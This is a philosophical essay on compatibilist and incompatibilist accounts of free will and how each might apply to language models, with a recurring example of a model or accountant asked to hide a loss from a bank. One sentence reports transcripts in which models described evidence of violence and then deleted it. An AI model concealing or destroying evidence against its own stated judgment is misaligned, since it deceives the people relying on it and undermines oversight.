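List wants more than a conditional. He holds that free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control. Causal control means the agent's own beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. He also considers these conditions jointly sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning.

Some philosophers, notably Harry Frankfurt, deny that acting freely requires alternatives. Daniel Dennett often uses the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers "Here I stand; I can do no other" but still seems to have acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

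List set out his account of alternatives in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, and *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* illustrates it with a toy model. A system with four exact states is enough to show how the account works. Two of these states, u₁ and u₂, differ in a detail too small to appear in any description of the accountant as a person, and in either state we would call her undecided. The laws of the system take u₁ to r, in which she refuses, and u₂ to c, in which she complies.

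| Exact state now | Exact state next | The accountant, described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | r | undecided, then refuses |
| u₂ | c | undecided, then complies |

Each exact state has one future, so the system is deterministic at the fine level. But "undecided" has two possible futures, refusing and complying. Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on the level of description. List proposes that "she could have complied" is a statement about the level of persons. It means that complying was possible given her situation and history as described at that level, which doesn't specify the position of every molecule.

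List thinks the second future is a real alternative, and doesn't just reflect ignorance of whether she was in u₁ or u₂. His reason is that the best explanations of human behaviour have to use the coarser level. An economist who explains a purchase assumes that the buyer had several options, evaluated them in light of her goals, and took one. A description of the buyer's neurons would leave out the options, so it would not explain the purchase. List argues that if a theory has to assume something to explain what happens, that is evidence that the thing is real. He compares this evidence for options to the evidence for gravity.

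A tossed coin also has two futures in this sense. "Spinning in the air" covers countless exact combinations of speed and angle, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. Since a coin doesn't choose anything, having alternatives in List's sense is a very weak requirement, and it is mainly his other two conditions that separate things that choose from things that don't. The coin lacks intentional agency because it has no goals and no picture of the world. It also lacks causal control because it has no desire for heads that could make a difference to how it lands.

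Adding these conditions to the toy system raises the question of how u₁ and u₂ differ. If the difference is random noise in a few neurons, the accountant's honesty doesn't explain why she refused rather than complied. If she cares more about honesty in u₁, that is a fact about her as a person, and a full description at that level should include it. The state "undecided, and cares a great deal about honesty" may then have only one possible future.

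List could reply that no description of a person's beliefs and values settles exactly what she will do. This may be true, but it is a claim about psychology that does not follow from the existence of levels. Peck's *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* makes the related argument that List is still committed to the hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to improve on.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes the main criticism of List's logic in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (2020). List defines what is possible for an agent by holding fixed only the past as described at the agent's level. An incompatibilist would also hold the physical past fixed, so List's definition presupposes compatibilism and can't be an argument for it.

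Birch then rebuilds van Inwagen's argument across the two levels. In the toy system, suppose the accountant was in fact in u₁. She had no choice about that, about the law that takes u₁ to r, or about the fact that r is a state in which she refuses. By Beta, she had no choice about refusing. Birch adds the third premise to connect the physical description to the personal one.

List has called it a category mistake for an argument to move between levels in this way. Birch answers that List himself does this when he says that facts about agents depend on physical facts. People also do it in ordinary speech, as when somebody says that she can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. Birch's argument assumes that an act is possible for an agent only if it is also physically possible. List could reply by denying this, as a compatibilist can, though many compatibilists would rather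 not.

*Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter 2019) uses a probabilistic model to reach a conclusion similar to Birch's. List had said that he would be refuted if someone showed that physical determinism makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise, and Gebharter claims to show this from assumptions List accepts. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* argues that List does not address the traditional problem. That seems right, at least for readers whose original worry was about the actual physical past. List has described a clear sense in which determined systems can have alternatives, but he hasn't shown that it was the sense in dispute.

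The critics also disagree with List about machines. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accuses him of conflating functional autonomy with the kind of free will that could ground responsibility. The paper argues that the second kind requires a capacity to revise one's ultimate ends, which presupposes consciousness and attitudes such as resentment, so no current AI system would qualify. It also warns that developers could escape blame by pointing to the free will of their products. This warning is worth taking seriously, but the charge of conflation is less fair, since List says explicitly that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility.

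Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, thinks some machines already meet List's three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes the two cases in his 2025 paper. Voyager is a language-model agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day drones. Martela says we have to assume that both have free will to understand and predict what they do, and that the same is true of currently available agents of this type.

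List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he doesn't claim that any current system has free will. He also objects to Martela's term "functional free will", because it suggests a lesser version of the real thing. On List's criteria, a system counts as a chooser only if viewing it as one explains it clearly better than not doing so. He thinks a chess computer fails this standard. A fictional drone can illustrate the conditions but isn't evidence that anything meets them. To judge whether Voyager meets the standard, one would have to compare the explanation in terms of goals and options with the best explanation that doesn't use them.

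### Randomness, prediction and ties

Making a language model's output random might seem to give it real alternatives. Engineers can already control how random the output is. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the output involves no chance. In sampling, it draws a token at random, with odds that depend on the temperature T.

Suppose the model's reply to the manager must begin with "No" or "Sure", which have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature (T) of 1, the probability of "No" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 0.73. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 0.88, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.62. As T approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, which is what greedy decoding gives.

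To make the draw at T = 1, the software produces a number between 0 and 1 and picks "No" if it is below 0.73. Most programs compute such numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called the seed, so the sampling is still deterministic and the same seed gives the same reply. The seeds are like u₁ and u₂ in the toy system. Each seed leads to one reply, while "this model, given this request" can lead to either.

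An engineer could take the numbers from radioactive decay instead. If quantum physics is as random as it appears, the past and the laws would no longer entail the reply, and the Consequence Argument would not apply to it. But the model would seem to gain nothing, because its scores would be the same and whether the next number fell below 0.73 would not depend on the bank or the loss.

Philosophers raise the same problem about people. If an undetermined event in the accountant's brain settles what she does, she seems to have no more control over it than over a roulette wheel in her head. McCarthy agrees that making a system probabilistic, quantum mechanical or chaotic doesn't affect whether it has free will.

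Randomness doesn't rule out choice either. If a model has a 0.99 chance of refusing a request because the bank would rely on the figures, but would have a 0.02 chance if the request were harmless, its behaviour still depends heavily on whether the request is harmful, despite the randomness. At a very high temperature, all tokens become almost equally likely and the output turns to gibberish, whatever the network has computed. So too much randomness can destroy a system's control over what it does, but a system can choose without any.

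Freedom does not require unpredictability either. Since List dislikes alcoholic drinks, his friends know what kind of drink he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. They can predict his choice because they understand his reasons. A colleague who has known the accountant for twenty years might be equally sure that she will refuse, and think well of her for it.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. McCarthy imagines Martians who can calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics, while a human opponent can only rule out obvious blunders. The program has the same options whoever is predicting its move.

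Chance looks most useful when reasons are tied. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, Swanepoel and Corks (2024) discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone with equally good reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She could flip a coin, but Chang thinks this is a poor way to choose a career. She could go over her reasons again. Or she could commit to something that had not yet settled the matter, such as a secret love of sequins, and make it her reason for choosing the trapeze. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, because an act of will creates it.

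Swanepoel and Corks compare this with groups of neural networks that vote on a question, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the vote is tied, the software may pick the animal that was more common in the training data, or the one with the higher average confidence across the networks. If that fails, it can follow an arbitrary rule that gives the same result every time, such as taking the answer of the lowest-numbered network, or it can draw at random.

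Swanepoel and Corks give the example of a high-stakes tie in which a manager must choose between two equally good job candidates, and decides to count one candidate's membership of a debate club as her reason. They argue that current AI cannot do this, and so lacks one feature of agency. Breaking the tie by an arbitrary rule or a random draw falls short in the same way, although only the draw leaves the outcome open. Indeterminism is therefore not what separates the manager from the voting networks.

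However, their evidence is about networks that sort things into categories. A language model could easily name the debate club as its reason for picking a candidate, but it is harder to tell whether the model has committed itself to anything. If it also favoured debaters in later ties, that would be some evidence of a commitment. If it named a new reason each time, we might suspect that the reasons had no bearing on its choices, and we should suspect the same of the manager if the manager's reasons kept changing.

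### The demand for an open future

Some incompatibilists believe that people have alternatives because determinism is false. *Undetermined* (Mitchell, 2025) defends this view against Robert Sapolsky, who thinks that a person's biology and history leave only one thing she can do. Mitchell, a neuroscientist, holds that low-level physics leaves many futures open, that the brain's components are noisy, and that earlier causes influence what a person does without making it inevitable.

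Mitchell thinks that the person, not the noise, makes the decision, by judging how much each consideration matters. A brain couldn't store the right weights for every situation in advance, since there are far too many possible combinations. He compares this to sentencing. A country's laws and precedents don't form an algorithm that gives the right sentence in every case, so a judge has to use judgment. Similarly, the accountant may never have had to weigh this particular loan against this particular manager.

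But new situations don't require an open future. A language model has no stored answer to the manager's request either. It computes from the text how strongly each part bears on the others, and with greedy decoding it does so without randomness. Mitchell also says that thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying physical processes were. Computers are a counterexample, because their components are noisy too, but engineers design them so that the noise almost never changes a result. Whether brains suppress their noise to the same degree is an empirical question, and Mitchell's claim that they don't is easier to defend.

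The philosopher Robert Kane answers the worry about roulette wheels by suggesting that a person's reasons cause her choice without guaranteeing it. If the accountant is torn, her concern for the bank might make refusal likely while her wish for the manager's goodwill leaves compliance possible. Either way, she would act for a reason of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this may restore some control, but that her reasons have earlier causes too, so she still isn't the ultimate source of what she does. Other incompatibilists say that the person herself, rather than any event in her, starts the chain of causes. Many philosophers find this kind of causation incoherent or impossible.

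If physical openness were enough for having alternatives, a model that took its random numbers from radioactive decay would have them, while the accountant would have none if her world were deterministic. Mitchell would not accept that this makes the model freer than she is. He regards a living organism as an integrated self that persists through time, not a machine with separable parts. In his view, an open future gives such a self room to act, but the self makes the choice its own.

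## When a choice expresses the chooser's own values

Several philosophers have tried to say what makes a choice the chooser's own without asking whether anything determined it. On their accounts, the accountant's refusal is her own if it is related in the right way to other facts about her, such as what she cares about or which reasons she can recognise. They disagree about which relation matters.

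### Jones and Black

This approach owes a lot to a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, the view, accepted by most philosophers until then, that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided.

He begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, we excuse him. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, we hold him responsible as usual, even if the threat would have been enough to make him act. The threat is equally irresistible in both versions, so we excuse the panicking Jones because the threat actually made him act.

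A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat, so Frankfurt adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and watches for signs of what Jones will decide. If Jones were about to decide otherwise, Black would force the decision he wants, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concludes that lacking alternatives excuses a person only if that lack was the sole reason he acted.

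A company could build something similar around a language model, with a filter that replaces any dishonest reply to the manager with a refusal. If the model refuses unaided, the filter does nothing. But the filter controls only what the manager sees, so the model could still have produced a dishonest reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), the same kind of problem weakens an older example from John Locke, in which a man wakes in a locked room and gladly stays because he likes who he is with. He couldn't have left, but he could have decided to try. To match Black, the company would need a device that steers the model's computation before the model settles on an answer.

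The main reply to Frankfurt, from Robert Kane, David Widerker and others, concerns the sign Black uses to predict Jones's decision. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something earlier determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after Black had chosen not to intervene. Either way, the critics say, Frankfurt hasn't described a person who is clearly responsible and has no alternatives.

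Derk Pereboom answers with the case of Joe, who is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. Joe could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether the reason will occur to him. If it did, a hidden device would make him choose to cheat. The reason never occurs to him, and he cheats without the device intervening. Critics respond that Joe could at least have brought the reason to mind.

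John Martin Fischer accepts for the sake of argument that a determined Jones might not be responsible. But even then, Black doesn't excuse him, because Black had no effect on what happened. This suggests that whether Jones is responsible depends on what actually produced his decision, though it doesn't show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Compatibilists have offered several accounts of how a decision must be produced for the person to be responsible for it.

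### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that a free person is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing her action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain desire to be one's will. The accountant wants both the manager's goodwill and honest accounts. If she also wants her concern for honesty to move her, and it does, she refuses of her own free will.

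Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and fights it but always loses. He wants the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. A wanton addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

Real addicts seldom fit the first description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* cites evidence that they avoid drugs when a police officer is beside them, forgo drugs for modest rewards, and often stay sober for days or weeks. So their desires are not literally irresistible. This weakens the example more than the theory, which requires only that a person could be moved by a desire she rejects.

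A more serious difficulty is that a second-order volition is just another desire. If the accountant's wish for goodwill doesn't automatically express her own values, it is unclear why her wish about that wish would. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. He later explained this commitment as being satisfied with the desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing how things stand. But a depressed person may have no interest in changing anything, including desires she would disown if she felt better.

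In a language model, a stated principle used to correct a first draft might serve as a second-order volition. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, discusses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs using explicit principles. He compares the result to an internalised "conscience". Suppose the model first drafts a reply agreeing to hide the loss, then applies a principle against letting a wish to please decide what goes into a financial report, and refuses in its revised draft. The principle would then have determined which of two trained tendencies the model acted on.

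To check this, a researcher could keep the draft fixed, remove or reverse the principle, and see whether the final answer changes. She could also supply a draft refusal based on a bad reason, such as the manager's rudeness. A filter that checked only the answer would let that draft through, but something that worked like a second-order volition should correct the reason.

Constitutional AI does much of this correcting during training. Developers train the model on the revised answers, and the finished model can then refuse without first drafting an answer or consulting a principle. It may have only a first-order disposition to refuse. Even if the model still corrects its answers, it follows the principle because training disposed it to, so Frankfurt's critics could ask why that disposition counts as the model's own.

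### Valuing and merely wanting

Watson (1975) argued in *Free Agency* that adding desires about other desires cannot explain why some desires have special authority. He distinguished what a person values from what she merely wants. Her values, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge that one course of action is best. Her motives are whatever moves her to act. In his view, she is free to the extent that she can get her motives to follow her values.

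One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he doesn't think doing so would be good in any way. If he did it, he would be acting on a desire but against his values.

Yet people sometimes act against their own judgment without feeling that anything has overpowered them. Someone may stay out with friends the night before an exam, think she ought to go home, and be wholeheartedly glad she stayed. Watson later conceded that such cases are a problem for his account. A defender of the account can say that she values the evening more than she admits. But if the defender infers her values from whatever she does wholeheartedly, the distinction between valuing and wanting no longer explains much.

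Another worry is that the account demands too much of children and of people with Alzheimer's disease, who have limited capacities for evaluation. Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson* gives this worry as an essay topic. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that many Alzheimer's patients still have convictions about what is worth doing, even when they can no longer work out how to do it. If so, a person can value things without having a worked-out view of how to live.

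A language model might have something like this if its training had given it a disposition to evaluate actions and that disposition also guided what it did. Researchers could ask the model whether it would be right to omit various losses from reports, and in separate conversations ask it to omit them. If the model says an omission would be wrong but makes it when asked, either some other tendency overrode its judgment, as might happen to the squash player, or the judgment was only something it had learned to write.

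Rivasseau's transcripts, in which models described evidence of violence and then deleted it, fit either reading. Researchers could decide between the two readings by training a model only on questions about what is right and checking whether its actions change to match. They would also need to know that the model's judgments are consistent, which researchers have tried to measure in other experiments.

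### Policies about reasons

Judgments about value often leave a choice open. Two accountants may agree that loyalty and candour both matter a great deal, yet one may decide to put candour first at work and the other loyalty. Michael Bratman argues that commitments like these express where a person stands. He is especially interested in people's policies about what to treat as a reason when they deliberate. For example, a man who sometimes wants revenge may have a policy of giving that desire no weight when he decides what to do, even though he still feels it.

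Bratman gives policies this role because they keep a person's life coherent over time. In Fleig-Goldstein's summary, Bratman sees intentions as stable, partial plans that help agents with limited resources coordinate their actions. The accountant decided long ago that a manager's convenience is no reason to change a figure, so she can prepare this year's report without reopening the question, and her colleagues can rely on her.

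A person can also feel alienated from a policy. A man who has always made it a rule never to ask for help may wish he could drop it. Bratman answers that a policy expresses a person's own values only if no other policy of the same kind conflicts with it.

Another difficulty is that people often act without consulting any policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He seems to owe an apology, though he never decided to break his promise. Bratman can reply that he is describing an especially strong form of self-government, and that a person can be responsible for some things without it.

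An instruction in the prompt could serve as a policy for a language model. Suppose the company's standing instructions tell the model never to count a manager's convenience as a reason to change a figure, and the model then spends several hours preparing the annual report. If the instruction works as a policy, it should still affect the fiftieth step, even if nobody has mentioned it since the start. The model should also give the same loss in the summary, the notes and the letter to the bank. This consistency isn't guaranteed. Fleig-Goldstein cites 2023 work that found models had trouble using information from the middle of long texts.

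Even an instruction that the model always follows might express the company's policy rather than the model's. The company can delete it, and the next conversation will go on as if it had never existed. A rule would be better evidence of the model's own policy if the model wrote it into its notes during a task, later kept it when given a weak reason to drop it, and gave it up when given a strong one.

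### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus less on how a person's attitudes are arranged and more on the process that produced her act. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, which suits the instructor. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have turned the car right himself. Sally couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did guide it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and think it is enough for responsibility.

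They give two conditions for it: the mechanism that led to the act must be the agent's own, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if it lets the agent recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and if it would lead the agent to act differently for a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. The test keeps the actual mechanism fixed while varying the reasons, so Black and the driving instructor don't affect the result, since neither did anything. The approach can also cover Randy, because the processes that direct attention normally respond to a person's goals, even if they failed him near the shop.

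Alfred Mele objected that Fischer and Ravizza's condition is too weak. He imagines a man so afraid of open spaces that he would miss his daughter's wedding rather than leave the house, though he would leave if the house caught fire. Because he would respond to one sufficient reason to leave, his mechanism meets the condition, but it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can say that the fire would set off a different mechanism. But then they need a general rule for telling mechanisms apart, and they don't provide one.

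Changing one fact at a time tests the accountant's responsiveness. The table compares the answers the reasons support with those of two cruder systems. One refuses any request to leave out a loss, and the other agrees whenever the request includes something that sounds like a justification.

| Change to the manager's request | What the reasons support | Refuses every such request | Accepts any justification |
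|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| The company has already disclosed the loss to the bank, and the report refers to that disclosure | Agree | Refuses | Agrees |
| The law forbids disclosing this loss | Leave it out, without implying that the figures are complete | Refuses | Agrees, and calls the figures complete |
| The law forbids disclosing a different loss | Refuse | Refuses | Agrees |
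| The manager writes from a new address | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |

If researchers changed only whether the bank already knew, the credulous system would look as responsive as the accountant. So they also need the case of the different loss, because it uses nearly the same words as the previous case but gives no reason to leave this loss out. A careful accountant might ask to see the disclosure or the law before answering. A model could do the same, and this would count in its favour if its answer then depended on what it read.

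A model may also recognise a reason without acting on it. It might write that leaving out the figures would mislead nobody because the bank already has them, and still refuse to leave them out. If its output is partly random, researchers have to run each version many times, since one refusal followed by one agreement could be due to chance.

A trained disposition could pass this test without any second-order volition or policy. A language model could therefore meet the condition on how it responds more easily on this account than on the other three.

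Ownership of the mechanism is harder. Fischer and Ravizza say that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing herself as the source of what it does and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame her for the results. They wanted this condition to exclude, among others, people in whom a manipulator has secretly installed a responsive mechanism. A model can write "I take responsibility" whenever asked. It would be better evidence of taking responsibility if the model found an error in last month's report and, without being told to, corrected it and warned the bank.

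### Conforming to a norm and adhering to it

A model might also get every row of the table right because its developers had trained it on similar cases. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes conforming to a norm, which only requires behaviour that fits it, from adhering to it, which requires a commitment. Someone can have a commitment and fail to live up to it, like a driver who cares about the speed limit but misses a sign. A committed person is ready to accept criticism and try to do better. A disposition doesn't require that readiness, and neither does a disposition to acquire dispositions. Getting hooked on social media easily, for example, doesn't make someone committed to using it.

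Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that doesn't require finding beliefs or desires inside the system. The researcher chooses a goal and an environment, then identifies the system's constraints, such as limited memory, time or information. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy available under those constraints would do better. He calls a system meta-reflective toward the goal if, when its constraints change, it changes its strategy to one that is resource-rational under the new constraints. A chess program that chooses moves by a rule suited to looking five moves ahead isn't meta-reflective if it keeps that rule once it can look fifty moves ahead.

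If the accountant loses access to the ledger, she might reconstruct the loss from bank statements. If she has only an hour to finish, she might report an estimate and label it as one. A researcher could take away a model's access to the company's files, or insert a false note saying that the auditors have approved the omission. A model that merely conformed to the norm might refuse the manager's familiar request but get the loss wrong as soon as the usual file was missing, whereas a model that adhered to the norm would look for another way to keep the report accurate.

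System A has a stronger commitment than system B when the constraints under which A fails are a proper subset of those under which B fails. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to embarrassment, the definition doesn't rank them.

The test can also distinguish people who behave alike. Suppose two vegans stranded on an island both eat meat. One thinks it is wrong but can't bear the hunger, while the other thinks veganism allows an exception for survival. If both became better at enduring hunger, the first might stop eating meat, but the second would still eat it.

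Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have limited commitments of this kind. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6, then apologise and agree if the user insisted it was 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. By contrast, when asked for a room with no elephant, some image generators drew a room with an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another elephant.

The arithmetic example is weak evidence, because a model that never changed its answers to sums would also stick to 6. Researchers would need to check that the model changes its answer when the user's correction is right. Fleig-Goldstein claims that observing meta-reflection *entails* that a commitment is present, but this follows only if one already accepts that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment.

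He accepts some odd results of that assumption. A toaster that fetched its own bread and ordered more when it ran out would be committed to toasting, though he does not think it would be responsible for anything. A machine that recycled only to fool people would still be committed to recycling. So a model that kept its reports honest under every constraint might still not value honesty for its own sake, and Watson would want to know whether it did before calling the refusal the model's own.

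### Porter's experiment

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) made an early attempt to test language models for compatibilist free will. Porter tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, setting the temperature to zero to remove chance from their answers. The criteria for free will included responsiveness to reasons and consistency with the models' own values.

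Each model had to decide whether a self-driving car should kill two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its one passenger. It also rated each outcome from −100 to +100. All four models sacrificed the passenger. When Porter said the passenger was the model's mother, all four sacrificed the pedestrians instead. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until each model changed its choice, and repeated the test with friends pressuring the model.

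| Model | Pedestrians needed to change its decision | With pressure from friends |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |

Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions and identify inconsistencies. All of them found some, three disagreed with earlier decisions, and two proposed changes to their moral framework. Porter concluded that the models had deliberated rationally and responded to reasons.

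The results show that the models' answers depended on the scenario. But Porter says the hypothesis would fail if the decisions stayed the same, so a system could pass by changing its decisions for bad reasons. The scenarios included no irrelevant change for comparison, such as a different colour of car. Porter also counts a model as reasons-responsive both when it adjusts its decisions to pressure from friends and when it later revises those decisions, so it is hard to see what pattern of changes would have counted against the models.

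The review has a similar problem because the prompt told the models to look for inconsistencies. A model that follows instructions may find some whether or not they matter, and Porter didn't try the same prompt on a consistent set of decisions. Porter also asked the models to reflect on any "cognitive dissonance" and reported that the models had experienced discomfort, but their answers are evidence only of what they wrote.

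The ratings are not good evidence of deliberation either. In the last round GPT-4 rated both outcomes at −100 and still chose one, while o1-preview gave ratings of −175 and −150 on a scale that stopped at −100. The models might have chosen first and produced numbers to match. Porter reports no repeated runs or reworded versions. A temperature of zero limits chance, but the tipping points might still have shifted if the wording had changed slightly.

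Porter also considers the objection that a model's values only reflect goals people encoded in it. Following Dennett, Porter replies that an agent's values need not be less authentic because of where they came from, provided the agent can reason about them and act on them coherently. The experiment can't test this reply because it varied the dilemmas, not how the models acquired their values.

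## Whether values set by training or upbringing can be one's own

The accountant didn't choose the parents and supervisors who taught her to care about honest figures, and the model didn't choose its training data. Porter, following Dennett, thinks this need not make an agent's values any less its own. Several philosophers disagree, arguing that nobody can be fully responsible for a choice that comes from values instilled by someone or something else.

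### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives a short argument of this kind, which he calls the Basic Argument. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in certain mental respects.
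3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. She could make that choice only if she already had some principles to choose by, such as values or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for that choice, she must have chosen those principles too, using still earlier principles, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

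Suppose that as a trainee the accountant saw a fraud ruin a client, resolved to become scrupulous, and did. Her refusal now comes from a trait she gave herself. But Strawson would ask why the client's ruin moved her when it might not have moved another trainee. She must already have cared about such things without having chosen to. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves but denies that this makes them truly responsible, because what they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on heredity and earlier experience. Chance may also play a part, but people aren't responsible for chance either.

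The same reasoning applies to a language model. Even if it chose the data for its own next round of training, it would choose using values that earlier training had given it.

Strawson's "true" responsibility is so strong that, if people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment for some of them. One could accept his conclusion and still think that the accountant deserves thanks. But Strawson believes that most people take themselves to have the stronger kind. In his example, someone going to buy a cake with her last ten pounds meets a charity collector on the steps of the shop. It seems to her that what she does next is entirely up to her, and it still does even if she accepts the Basic Argument.

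Critics mostly reject the demand that people create themselves. McKenna says in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that such conditions only express what incompatibilists already believe, so they can't support that belief. *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (2018) points to a conflict within common sense. People often admire a woman for being kind since childhood without asking whether she chose to be, but they may also soften towards a violent man when they learn how his parents treated him. If ordinary opinion supports both reactions, Strawson can't rely on it to establish his second and third steps.

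### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom starts from judgements about cases instead of a general requirement. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum deliberates and then kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, explains that Pereboom designed Plum to meet the main compatibilist conditions. Plum acts in character, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he can recognise and respond to reasons, including moral ones. Only the source of his selfishness varies:

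- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning by remote technology. In the original version they produce all his mental states from moment to moment.
- **Case 2.** The neuroscientists can't control Plum directly, but when they created him they programmed him to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time.
- **Case 3.** Plum's home and community trained him to weigh reasons in the same way, when he was too young to resist.
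- **Case 4.** Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world and turned out equally selfish.

Pereboom then argues:

1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects his responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is any other ordinary person in a deterministic world.

He adds that the best explanation for all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

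Some critics objected that Plum in the original Case 1 is hardly an agent. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes a later version in which the scientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. Pressing the button makes his reasoning more selfish, and he wouldn't have killed Ms White otherwise, but he still does the reasoning. Pereboom also has a version in which a machine that nobody operates produces Plum's states, in case readers are reacting only to the scientists.

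Alfred Mele's zygote argument moves the interference back to conception. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic world and knows its laws and its present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg, or zygote, that will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie thinks the matter over, judges a certain act best and performs it, bringing about the event. He has excellent self-control, his beliefs are good enough for informed deliberation, and nobody coerces him. Mele's argument is:

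1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. For freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic world.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele himself is undecided about the first premise. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases don't support the argument either.

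Mickelson (2015) objects to the conclusion because, even if both premises are true, they show only that determinism and free will never occur together, not that determinism takes free will away. A variation by Mele suggests that determinism may not be the cause. He adds to Case 2 a tiny chance, every few seconds, that Plum's program will incapacitate him, though it never does. Plum's act is now undetermined, but he seems no more responsible for it than before.

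Mickelson and Neil Levy therefore suggest that the real problem is constitutive luck, which is luck in the traits that make someone who she is. Plum had no say in becoming selfish, whether or not determinism is true. If that is the problem, the cases support Strawson's conclusion, and incompatibilists who believe in free will can't avoid it by denying determinism.

### Designed machines

A language model has much in common with Ernie and with Plum in Case 2. Its developers choose its data and decide what to reward because they want it to behave in certain ways later. If the model refuses to hide the loss, somebody at the company probably hoped it would refuse such requests. The model also had no earlier values for the training to replace.

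Diana can deduce exactly what Ernie will do, whereas models often surprise their developers. This difference probably doesn't make the model's values more its own. If Diana had miscalculated and Ernie had done something else, his relation to his values would have been the same.

Hallman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Zygotes, and Free Will*, uses the resemblance to argue against human free will. She assumes that strong AI, roughly a machine with a mind comparable to a person's, is possible. She then argues that such a robot couldn't act freely, because its design would leave it without the necessary control. But she holds that the robot wouldn't differ from people in any relevant way, so if people turn out to be determined in the appropriate way, they aren't free either.

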